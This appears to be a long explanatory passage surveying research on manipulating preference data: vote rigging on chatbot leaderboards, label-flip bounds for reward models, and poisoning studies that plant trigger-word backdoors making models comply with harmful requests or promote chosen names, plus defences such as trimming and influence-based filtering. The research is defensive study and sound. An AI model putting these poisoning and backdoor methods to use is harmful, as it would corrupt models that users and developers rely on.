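An outsider can't normally delete or reverse votes that a platform has already recorded, but can cast new ones. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes the attack mentioned earlier, in which a few hundred votes among 1.7 million changed the top rankings. According to Huang and colleagues, the attack could change a model's rank even with votes that didn't involve that model. This fits their own finding about dropped votes, because a model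 also gains a place when a rival's score falls below its own.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues compared a version of this vote-rigging attack with one based on influence. They ran simulations on seven datasets, where the goal was to move a model one place, into or out of a top group. The vote-rigging attack used about 92 interventions on average, and the influence-based attack used about 74.

These budgets are much larger than the two drops that changed Chatbot Arena's leader. An attacker who adds votes has to work with the comparisons the platform offers, whereas someone searching for votes to drop can choose the most useful ones from the entire record. Min and colleagues' dataset was also about 30 times as large. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues let their method choose both the models and the winner for each added vote, nine votes were enough to change the leader in the smaller Chatbot Arena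 dataset.

Several of Chatbot Arena's creators co-wrote another 2025 study of such attacks and how to limit them, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. Platforms can also search their own data for influential votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues suggest that when a few votes would change the order, a platform could delay the update, collect more comparisons between the affected models, or report the result more cautiously. They advise against treating influential votes as invalid.

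## Reward models: flips that change verdicts on answers nobody compared

The operators of a leaderboard can settle a close verdict by collecting more votes between the two models. A reward model mostly judges answers that nobody has compared, so the labels behind its verdicts belong to other answers, often to other prompts. The reach of a single flip is easiest to see when the reward is linear in features of the text:

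r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + wₙφₙ(x, y)

Each φ is a number that describes answer y to prompt x, such as its length, and each w is a weight that training fits to the labels. The last layer of a typical reward model has this form, and its features φ are the few thousand numbers that the underlying language model computes from the text.

The formulas for one score per item still apply if we replace the difference vector, which had +1 for one item and −1 for the other, with the difference v between the two answers' features. A flip still shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, but it now changes weights that every answer shares.

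### Twenty-one flips that reach every prompt

Suppose a reward model's only feature is length, which is 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. People compare a long answer with a short one on 1,000 different prompts, and the long answer wins 520 times. The fitted weight is ln(520/480), or 0.08, so the model ranks long answers above short ones on every prompt, including prompts outside the data. Flipping 20 of the long answers' wins ties the count at 500 to 500, and flipping one more makes the fitted weight negative. These 21 flips, 2.1% of the labels, reverse every verdict between a long and a short answer.

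Sharing a weight also makes individual verdicts harder to reverse. If each answer had its own free score, one flip could reverse a verdict. With the shared weight here, no verdict reverses until the 21st flip, which reverses all of them.

The count can be much lower if the feature is word count. With a single feature, the fitted weight is positive when the winning answers contain more words in total than the losing ones. Suppose the two answers differ by 100 words in 900 of the comparisons, and the longer one wins 468 to 432. In the other 100, they differ by 1,000 words, and the longer one wins 52 to 48. The longer answer still wins 520 times, and the winners have 36 × 100 + 4 × 1,000 = 7,600 more words than the losers. Flipping a win by a margin of 1,000 words cuts that lead by 2,000, so four flips are enough to reverse the verdict.

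On a leaderboard, flipping a vote between two models moves the gap between them at least as much, to first order, as flipping any other vote. This need not hold for a reward model. In this example, flipping the label on a pair whose answers differ by 1,000 words moves the verdict on a pair that differs by 100 words ten times as far as flipping the second pair's own label.

### A few features carry much of the signal in real data

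Real answers differ in more than length, but a few dozen features can explain much of what a reward model learns. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied seven preference datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small network to describe how two answers differ using 32 features, about four of which apply to any given pair. They then had a language model put the features into words. Predictions from these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

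They also estimated how much an answer's chance of winning changes when it has a feature, compared with when its rival has it, holding length constant. Half of that change is the feature's lead over an even split. Multiplying that lead by the share of pairs in which the feature appears roughly estimates the share of labels an adversary would have to flip to cancel the preference.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate, percentage points | Share of pairs | Rough share of labels to flip |
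|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% | 4.3% |
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% | 2.5% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% | 0.6% |
| Reddit | Jokes instead of giving advice | +3 | 11% | 0.2% |

A few flips can therefore reverse the learned preference about a rare feature, even when people feel fairly strongly about it. The estimate ignores overlap between features, so cancelling a preference that other features also reflect would take more flips than estimated.

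Changing labels can also improve a reward model. Voters on LMArena tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic answers. When Movva and colleagues relabeled the harmful examples, safety on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, improved by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

### How many flips change one new verdict

A linear reward model is a logistic regression on feature differences, so experiments on ordinary classifiers give some idea of how many flips it takes to change a single new verdict. In the relabeling experiments described earlier, Yang, Xu and Yu estimated how many reversed labels would change one prediction. The table compares their averages with the number of training examples that would have to be removed instead, found with a method from *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (Yang, Jain and Wallace, 2023).

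| Training data | Labels | Average flips | Share flipped | Average removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 0.3% | 440 |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 2.0% | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 0.5% | 412 |

These counts are approximate, since retraining didn't always confirm the predicted change. Changing a verdict takes 4.6 to 8.4 times as many removals as flips, well above the factor of two for evenly matched items. The ratio is higher when the model already predicts the influential labels.

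Sometimes changing a single label is enough to change a verdict. Yang, Xu and Yu deliberately mislabeled 1,000 of the hate-speech examples, and the classifier then flagged "We will never forget their heroism." as hate. Correcting the label of one training text, "TRUTH NO LIE.", removed the flag.

The predicted probability only partly indicates how easily a prediction can be overturned. Yang, Jain and Wallace found that the number of removals needed to change a prediction is correlated with the probability but adds information to it, and on the hate-speech data a few flips could overturn some predictions the model made with high confidence. Accuracy can also be a poor measure of this fragility. When Yang, Xu and Yu raised the share of random label errors from 0 to 30%, the average number of flips needed to change a prediction fell clearly while accuracy barely changed. The errors shrink the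 model's leads without changing their sign, so fewer further flips are needed to reverse them.

### Reaching a chosen reward

An adversary may want the model to learn a particular set of weights, which usually takes more flips than reversing one verdict. Yang, Xu and Lai derived a minimum number of flips for the linear version of DPO introduced earlier. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the clean labels, evaluated at the target weights. Training on the corrupted data ends at the target only if the flips shift this gradient by a total of −g.

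The norm of a vector, written ‖g‖, is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Yang, Xu and Lai scale the features so that no answer's feature vector has a norm above 1. Two answers can then differ by at most 2, and one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β, where β is the DPO setting that controls how closely training stays to the reference model. The number of flips therefore satisfies

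flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

For a fixed g, a smaller β makes each flip weaker. But β also multiplies the clean labels' contribution to g, so lowering it doesn't necessarily raise the number of flips needed.

We can check the bound on the length example, treated as a linear reward with β = 1. If the target weight is zero, the expected number of wins for long answers is 500 and the data contain 520, so ‖g‖ is 20. The bound gives ten flips because it allows for feature differences of up to 2, but the differences here are all 1, so the actual number is 20. If the target is the mirror image of the original reward, with a weight of −0.08, then ‖g‖ is 40 and the attack takes 40 flips, although 21 are enough to reverse the verdict.

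The difference can grow with more features, because a target reward fixes every weight, while reversing a verdict only requires one weighted sum to change sign. Someone who wants to reverse it can pick whichever reward does so with the fewest flips.

### Proofs that K flips are not enough

Yang, Xu and Lai also give certificates, which prove that no set of K flips can reach the target. One depends on how far the flips' shifts point in the same direction. Let B be the norm of the largest shift and μ the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two shifts. If the attacker will accept a leftover gradient of norm ε, then K flips can't succeed when ‖g‖ is larger than ε and

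(‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

K flips can move the gradient by KB if their shifts are all parallel (μ = 1), but by only √K × B if the shifts are all perpendicular (μ = 0). Moving the gradient by 20B would therefore take 20 flips in the first case and 400 in the second.

In the length example, all the shifts are parallel, so the condition for a target weight of zero becomes 400 > K². The certificate therefore rules out 19 flips, and this bound is exact because 20 flips succeed. A second certificate requires ‖g‖ − ε to exceed √K times the spectral norm of the matrix of all the shifts, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For 1,000 parallel shifts of norm 1, the spectral norm is √1,000, or about 31.6, so this certificate can't rule out even one flip.

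Because μ is a maximum, two nearly parallel comparisons are enough to bring it close to 1, and a large dataset is likely to contain such a pair. The first certificate then adds little to the simple bound based on the largest shift. A certificate for one target reward also doesn't guarantee that a verdict will survive the same number of flips, because another reward might reverse it with fewer.

A lemma in the same paper lets us certify individual verdicts. If the curvature of the loss is at least m in every direction, K flips can move the fitted weights by at most 2βK/m, so a verdict is safe if that distance is too small to close its score gap. But the logistic loss flattens as predictions become confident, so the only curvature guaranteed everywhere comes from the penalty on large weights. If that penalty adds a curvature of 1 in the length example, the bound can't rule out that a single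 flip changes the verdict. Changing it actually takes 21 flips because the curvature near the fitted weight is about 250.

Finding the smallest set of flips that reaches a target is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large dataset. Yang, Xu and Lai proposed two search algorithms, BAL-A and BMP-A, and tested them on small subsets of the Stanford Human Preferences data, which was collected from Reddit. They built each target from a hidden set of flips, seven of 50 comparisons for BAL-A and ten of 401 for BMP-A. Both algorithms could recover the hidden flips under favorable conditions, but these tests don't measure how many flips an arbitrary target would take in a full-sized dataset.

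### Why few features and much data help an attacker

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing attack and looks for a smaller set of flips that would teach the model the same reward. Such a set often exists because a linear fit depends on the labels only through the feature totals of the winning answers, just as a Bradley–Terry fit depends only on each item's total wins. Two sets of flips that change the feature totals equally therefore produce the same reward.

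For example, suppose one winner is longer than its rival, a second is more polite, and a third is both. If the differences are of equal size, flipping the third label can replace flipping the first two, because it changes the totals by the same amount.

To find the cheapest replacement, Kusaka and colleagues let labels change by fractions, as if many people had judged each pair. Let ζ₀ list the original attack's changes to the N labels, and let Φ be the table of feature differences. The problem is to choose new changes ζ that

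minimise Σ|ζᵢ|, subject to Φζ = Φζ₀

while keeping every label between 0 and 1. This is a convex program, so a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. There are n equations, one per feature, and N unknowns. If n is much smaller than N, many different sets of changes satisfy the equations, and the attacker can pick the cheapest. If n is at least as large as N and no feature pattern repeats another, the original attack is the only solution.

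The number of flips needed to teach a given reward generally grows with the dataset. More data also gives the attacker more pairs to choose from, so a carelessly planned attack wastes a larger share of its flips. More features reduce that waste. Kusaka and colleagues proved that adding features never lowers the minimum number of flips needed to reach the same reward.

Their bounds on the cost come from splitting ζ₀ into a part that changes the feature totals, Pζ₀, and a part that doesn't. The minimum cost is at least the sum of the squared entries of Pζ₀ divided by its largest absolute entry. It is at most the cost of the original attack, and also at most the sum of the absolute entries of Pζ₀ if applying Pζ₀ keeps every label between 0 and 1.

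Suppose 200 random flips in the length example reverse 104 wins by long answers and 96 by short ones, leaving 512 to 488. Every entry of Pζ₀ then has size 0.008, and the lower bound is 1,000 × 0.008² / 0.008 = 8. Flipping eight wins by long answers meets this bound exactly and gives the same 512 to 488, so the other 192 flips were unnecessary.

On synthetic data with many features, the minimum total label change lay between the lower bound and the sum of absolute entries, which differed by a factor of three to four. Reductions in the total label change appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. Real labels can't change by fractions, so Kusaka and colleagues round the solution. On large synthetic datasets with one label per pair, rounding changed the attack's effect by about a tenth.

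They then tested the method on an earlier attack that flips 5% of labels to make language models write longer answers. The table shows how much the method reduced the flip rate.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Phi-3.5-mini (3,072 features) | Llama-2-7b (4,096) | Llama-2-13b (5,120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 160,800 | 30.4% | 29.8% | 20.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 73,907 | 13.4% | 10.6% | 8.2% |
| Social-Reasoning-RLHF | 3,820 | none | none | none |

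The savings grow with the number of comparisons and shrink with the number of features, as the theory predicts. Kusaka and colleagues set aside a fifth of the smallest dataset for testing, which left fewer comparisons than any of the models had features.

On HH-RLHF, the attack that used fewer flips also had a weaker effect, so the reduction in flips overstates its advantage. With Phi-3.5-mini, it used 30% fewer flips but produced only half the increase in length. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its effect was about the same or larger.

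### Strong preferences make indirect verdicts fragile

Some verdicts on new pairs are fragile because the comparisons behind them are lopsided. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) studies the predicted preference between A and B when people have compared each of them only with C. The A–B reward gap is then the sum of the A–C and C–B gaps.

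In their example, A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time, which implies that A beats B 67% of the time. If a trained model instead gives A a 98.01% chance against C, the prediction for A against B falls to 50%. If it gives A a 99.99% chance, the prediction rises to 99.5%. (The paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its formula.) Changing a preference that the data cover by about one percentage point can therefore move the prediction for an uncompared pair to near certainty or to an even split.

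Flip counts show the same weakness. Suppose A and B each have 100 comparisons with C and none with each other.

| A's record against C | B's record against C | Implied chance that A beats B | Flips to reverse A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67–33 | 50–50 | 67% | 18 |
| 99–1 | 98–2 | 67% | 2 |

The predicted probability is the same in both rows, but the second verdict depends on a difference of one win. A reward model trained on a dataset that mainly compares good answers with obviously bad ones will have this problem when it ranks two good answers.

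The effect is large only when both known preferences are strong and in opposite directions. Under Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, if every combination of the two known probabilities were equally common, a small change in one would move the unknown probability more than twice as far in 7% of cases, and more than ten times as far in 0.3%. Real datasets could have far more such cases if most of their preferences are strong.

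Xu and Kankanhalli also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on artificial preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of the examples, the second beat the third at a rate that varied between datasets, and no example compared the first with the third. Small changes in the second rate could move the model's learned preferences from near 0 to near 1. Some of the large jumps happened where the theory didn't predict them, and the researchers suspect this was due to existing biases in the model or difficulties in training.

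They prove that models of rankings of three or more answers are less sensitive than the Bradley–Terry model, though rankings cost more to collect. Weakening strong preferences would also reduce sensitivity, but the reward model would be less faithful to what people chose.

### What changes when the whole network learns

The bounds on reaching a target assume fixed features, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features and therefore the effect of each flip. Several rewards may also fit the labels equally well, so the learned reward can depend on the starting weights and the training algorithm.

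Kusaka and colleagues could therefore calculate only how many flips it would take to make the target one of the possible results of training. In the worst case, the network learns features that reduce the n equations to one, so the attacker has to match only a single total. The minimum number of flips could then be very low, but they consider this too pessimistic because real training may never find such features. In their tests on language models, they calculated the flips as if the starting features were fixed, then trained the whole network. The reductions in flips on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF therefore show that the linear theory can still be a useful approximation.

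Influence functions offer another approximation. For a neural reward model, the influence of a comparison on some quantity f, such as a score gap, is

−(gradient of f)ᵀ H⁻¹ (gradient of the comparison's loss)

This is the earlier influence calculation with the network's gradients in place of feature differences. It estimates the effect of giving a comparison slightly more weight. The difficulty is the curvature matrix H, which has a row and a column for every trained parameter.

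Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, made the calculation practical for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B with 42 million trained parameters. They approximated the inverse of H and compressed each comparison's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, compression took 11.1 hours, and computing the influences took another 92 seconds.

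To test whether influence can find bad labels, the researchers flipped 6.56% of 15,000 HH-RLHF labels to favor longer answers. They then looked for labels that increased the model's error on a separate set of comparisons in which the better answer was short. Ranking labels by influence put a random flipped label above a random unflipped one 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for other methods that score each label. It did so 71% of the time for flips that favored flattering answers.

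The method also found errors in the original data. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. But they judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct and 15 to be ties, so reversing all 100 would have introduced many new errors.

Results depend on which comparisons are used as a reference. Fifty were enough if they resembled the training data, but the 80% figure fell to 62% when the researchers took them from another dataset. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) also reports promising results for filtering noisy labels, though only on one small dataset because the method takes a lot of computation. Gradient similarity, a simpler measure, was better than influence functions at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

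None of this gives a reliable flip count for a neural reward model. Min, Lee and colleagues note that they can't feasibly check their approximation against exact influences at this scale. As with simpler models, only retraining can show whether a verdict changes. Retraining also varies from run to run, so one reversed verdict doesn't show that the flips caused it.

### Removing the pairs that could do the most damage

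Developers can limit the damage without knowing which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes removing the comparisons whose flips would shift the gradient most. In linear DPO, the size of that shift is the same whichever answer is labeled better, so a developer can calculate it before training and an attacker can't disguise it by flipping the label.

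If the developer expects at most K flips, the Trim-K method drops the K comparisons with the largest possible shifts and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps those comparisons but reduces their weight, most for those with the largest possible shifts.

Trimming can introduce error even when every label is honest, because the remaining data may favor a different reward. Yang, Xu and Lai bound the total error in the average gradient by adding the error from trimming to the largest error that K flips could still cause. If N is the original number of comparisons and δ is the most a flip can still shift one comparison's gradient after trimming, the flips can move the average gradient by at most Kδ/(N − K).

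This guarantee is useful only if flipping a few of the comparisons would shift the gradient much more than flipping the others. If every flip would shift it equally, by s, an attacker who flips 30% of the labels can move ordinary DPO's average gradient by at most 0.3s. After trimming 30% of the data, the remaining flips can move it by at most 0.43s, and the loss of honest data can move it by as much as 0.6s more.

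In the word-count example, removing all 100 comparisons with a 1,000-word difference would leave a record of 468 to 432 and raise the flip count from 4 to 19. But a developer who expected four flips would remove only four of these comparisons, and the other 96 would be just as useful to an attacker.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences with 30% of the labels flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. They measured how far the trained model's policy, the probabilities it gives to possible answers, diverged from the policy of a model trained on clean labels. A divergence of zero means the two policies are identical.

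| Attack | Without trimming | Trimmed | Softly trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips the pairs with the largest possible shifts | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.064 |
| Aims at a chosen policy (BMP-A) | 0.130 | 0.118 | 0.123 |

The first attack is close to the best case for trimming because it concentrates on the comparisons that trimming removes. The targeted attack chooses flips for their direction as well as their size, so trimming misses many of them. All three figures in the second row also include a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values, so trimming accounts only for the reduction from 0.130 to 0.118.

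In tests on three datasets, both forms of trimming combined with the penalty beat ordinary DPO when 20% to 30% of the labels were flipped, but when fewer were flipped, the lost data and the penalty could do more harm than they prevented. Developers also have to guess K. If the guess is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, they throw away more honest comparisons than they need to.

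## Poisoning experiments: budgets and effects

Several research teams have trained models on deliberately corrupted preference data, altering between 0.3% and 10% of public datasets. Their results look consistent only when grouped by the attack's goal and by whether the researchers stopped at the reward model or used it to train a language model.

Three of the main studies flipped existing labels. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tried to make a model write longer answers, which cost more when developers charge by length. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tried to move one chosen answer to the top or bottom of a reward model's ranking. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that made the model comply with harmful requests only when the prompt contained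 a trigger word.

Two other studies also changed the text of the comparisons. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) injected new comparisons to make a model praise or criticise a chosen company or group. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) planted triggers in 22 models, some to insert a name into answers and some to make answers worse.

| Study | Models | Data | Change | Number | Share |
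|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF-30K | Flips | About 90 | 0.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | Flips | About 16,500 | 5% |
| Rando and Tramèr | LLaMA-2, 7B and 13B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness part | Flips plus a trigger | 212 to 4,253 | 0.5% to 10% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 3B and 11B | Stanford Human Preferences | Injections | 3,500 | 1% |
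| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 3B and 11B | HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | Injections | 2,000 | 4.6% |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | HH-RLHF | Altered answers plus a trigger | About 4,800 | 3% |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | UltraFeedback | Flips plus a trigger | – | 5% |

B stands for billions of parameters. These are all open models released by 2024, so the exact budgets may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

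### Narrow goals take fewer flips

Lowering a reward model's overall accuracy takes more flipped labels than any other goal, because nearly every honest label counteracts the flipped ones. In the HH-RLHF experiment described earlier, flipping 10% of the labels at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Changing a single habit, such as answer length, takes fewer flips. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels, and the language model they trained wrote answers averaging 86 tokens (word fragments), up from 63. Its answers were longer than the clean model's on 73% of prompts, compared with 57% for a cruder attack that flipped as many labels. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%, but the language model's share of harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9%. A similar attack on 5% of the labels raised the frequency of exclamation marks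 from 1.7% to 76%.

Before the attack, the reward model ranked the longer answer higher in 41.5% of test pairs, and afterwards in 50.2%. Removing its bias towards short answers, without creating one towards long answers, was apparently enough to make the language model write more.

Moving one answer took far fewer flips. Wu and colleagues started with the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest. Flipping about 90 labels moved it above all the answers they compared it with, and the same number of flips was enough to move the top answer to the bottom. Overall accuracy hardly changed. They ran this experiment only once because it required so much computation.

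The dataset partly explains the low number. It covers a limited set of prompts and repeats many answers, so a small group of labels can largely determine one answer's score. But length varies in almost every comparison, so an attacker targeting length has to outweigh many more honest labels.

Poisoning was less effective on other data. On 4,500 comparisons of product reviews, full success required flipping 5% of the labels for a neural network and 10% for a linear model. For two of three simulated robots, flipping 10% of the labels raised the worst movement above only about half of the others. The 0.3% figure therefore applies to one dataset and shouldn't be treated as a general threshold.

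### A trigger needs few comparisons to corrupt a reward model

Honest comparisons provide almost no evidence about a word that never appears in them, so they do little to counteract an attacker's trigger. Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy of their 7B reward model, which is how often it scored the harmless answer above the harmful one.

| Share poisoned | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
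|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

When accuracy is below 50%, the model scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. If the trigger reversed every verdict, accuracy would be about 26%, so an attacker gains little by poisoning more than 5% of the data. The 13B model was about as vulnerable. Without the trigger, both models stayed close to their original accuracy, so an ordinary test would not reveal the backdoor.

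### Why the language model can resist a corrupted reward model

Rando and Tramèr then used these reward models to train language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. The backdoor carried over only when they had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. That is ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model.

The difference comes from who writes the answers. The reward model learns from answers already in the dataset, whose labels the attacker can flip. During PPO, the language model writes its own answers and the reward model scores them. A harmful answer gets its inflated score only if the language model writes one, which a model trained to be harmless rarely does. PPO also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point.

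For example, suppose the model gives a harmful answer to 1% of the prompts that contain the trigger. If 0.5% of the 42,500 prompts contain the trigger, one pass through the data produces about two harmful answers to reward. If 5% contain it, one pass produces about 21.

More poisoning also makes the reward model more confident in its reversed verdicts, so each harmful answer can earn a larger reward. This seems to matter separately from how many prompts with the trigger the model sees during training. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack failed after one pass of PPO but succeeded after two. The resulting backdoor was still weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the model had seen more of these prompts.

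Rando and Tramèr assumed that developers reuse the reward model's prompts during PPO, as Anthropic's researchers had suggested. If developers used new prompts, the trigger would probably never appear, and the language model would not be trained to respond to it. A backdoor limited to prompts about murder worked when 3% of the data was poisoned, but it had little effect on other harmful topics.

Baumgärtner and colleagues used a simpler method called best-of-N. The language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the language model is trained on the answers it picked. The table shows how often the 3B reward model scored an answer with the attacker's message higher than the answer people had originally preferred.

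| Data | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 22% | 88% | 71.8% and 71.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 65% | 90% | 72.6% and 72.7% |

Six of the 24 attacks on the language model failed despite these strongly corrupted reward models. An attack counted as a success if, after three rounds, the attacker's message appeared in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers and that share was rising. Ten of the 12 attacks that promoted something reached at least 95%. Attacks that criticised something did much worse, and five ended at 3% or less.

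The attack always succeeded if the language model included the message in more than 5.3% of its answers before best-of-N began. Sampling helps explain why. If 5% of answers contain the message, a batch of 32 has an 81% chance of including at least one, which the poisoned reward model can then select. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance falls to 3%. The researchers had also put poisoned answers into the data for the language model's initial fine-tuning, which taught it to write such messages.

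### DPO removes this obstacle

DPO trains directly on the labeled answers, so the language model never has to generate the harmful answer itself during training. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in 7B models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data. They say PPO requires poisoning 4% or more, which is close to Rando and Tramèr's result.

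The same budget can have very different effects on different models. Fu and colleagues altered 3% of HH-RLHF and trained models on it with DPO to make them mention a chosen name, such as Tesla, when a trigger was present. Averaged over four names, the frequency of mentions rose by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b and by 82 points for Qwen-1.5-14b. Without the trigger, most models behaved almost as usual.

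Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 points for the 14B model and 54 points for the 32B model. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger of two models was less affected, but neither was affected much. The effect also varied by trigger, from 5 to 97 points across eight triggers tested on Llama-3-8b with the same name and budget.

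The second attack, on 5% of UltraFeedback, reduced the helpfulness scores of answers by 21 to 58 points when the trigger was present. Truthfulness fell by at most 20 points and honesty by at most 12.

Triggers the attacker never planted can also activate a backdoor. In one test, every prompt stated the current year, with 2024 or 2025 in the poisoned comparisons and 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which never appeared in training, so the model had apparently learned something like "after 2023" as the trigger.

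Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoned share r from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a formula for how often a name appears. For Tesla and Llama-3-8b, it is

log(frequency) = 143.37r − 7.41

Each additional percentage point of poisoned data therefore multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model's behavior, but their formula doesn't support this for very small amounts. Poisoning 0.1% of the data would raise the frequency only from 0.06% to 0.07%. The formula also can't hold at larger shares, because for another name, the fit for the same model predicts a frequency of 188% when 3% of the data is poisoned.

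### Does an attacker need a fixed share or a fixed number?

Collecting more honest comparisons increases the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs if the attack requires a fixed share of the data, but gives no protection if it requires a fixed number. Both can happen, depending on whether the honest data provide evidence about the behavior the attacker wants to change.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses how many synthetic comparisons an attacker needs for RLHF or DPO to produce a chosen target policy. Yang, Xu and Lai cite it when they argue that flipping labels is practical because it doesn't require injecting many new pairs.

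For a linear reward, the number of injected pairs needed to reverse a preference grows in proportion to the dataset because the gradient they must cancel grows too, while the most that one pair can contribute stays the same. Ten times as many honest comparisons from the same source make that gradient about ten times as large. In the earlier example, where long answers won 520 to 480, it takes 41 injected wins for short answers to reverse the preference. If the record were 5,200 to 4,800, it would take 401, which is also about 4% of the honest comparisons.

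A backdoor can be an exception to this rule. Suppose the honest data give harmful answers a score 1 point below harmless ones, and the reward model has a separate weight w that raises the score of harmful answers when the trigger is present. The trigger never appears in the honest data, so only the poisoned comparisons and any penalty on large weights determine w. If the penalty is λw²/2 and all m poisoned comparisons favor the harmful answer, w exceeds 1 and the verdict reverses when m is greater than 2λ. With λ = 10, that takes 21 comparisons, whether the honest comparisons number ten thousand or ten million. But if the developer increases λ in proportion to the size of the dataset, the number needed grows in proportion too.

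Experiments on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from large amounts of text, are consistent with this. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, even though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. The team found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

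These results don't contradict the analysis of preference data. Nika and colleagues consider an attacker who injects comparisons to impose a whole policy, and honest comparisons may conflict with much of that policy. Souly and colleagues study backdoors planted with documents, where little of the clean text affects how the model responds to the trigger.

It is less clear whether planting a backdoor through preference labels takes a fixed number of poisoned comparisons or a fixed share of the dataset. Rando and Tramèr varied the poisoned share of one dataset, so the number and the share rose together, as they did in Fu and colleagues' experiments. The roughly 2,100 poisoned comparisons with which a backdoor survived PPO would be 0.2% of a dataset of one million. If the attack requires 5%, it would take 50,000.

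### Defences that look for unusual labels

A common defence is to remove the examples that a trained model fits worst, on the theory that false labels fit poorly. This is difficult with preference data because honest people often disagree. Wang and colleagues removed the worst-fitting 5% of the comparisons and retrained. The share of prompts on which the poisoned model wrote longer answers than the clean one fell from 73% to 65%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%. The filter probably removed useful safety labels as well as false ones.

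Wu and colleagues tried the same idea, a method that looks for statistical outliers, and a method that adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it. None of the three had a significant effect on their language-model attack, even though the attack used only 0.3% of the labels. The noise method worked better on product reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion.

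Changing the training loss made a modest difference. Fu and colleagues compared five losses on Llama-2-7b. The trigger lowered scores by an average of 30 points with ordinary DPO and 29 points with rDPO, the correction for random flips described earlier. The small difference is unsurprising because rDPO assumes that flips are unrelated to the content of the prompt. The drop was smallest, at 23 points, with a loss called IPO, but poisoning also changed the IPO model's behavior more when the trigger was absent.

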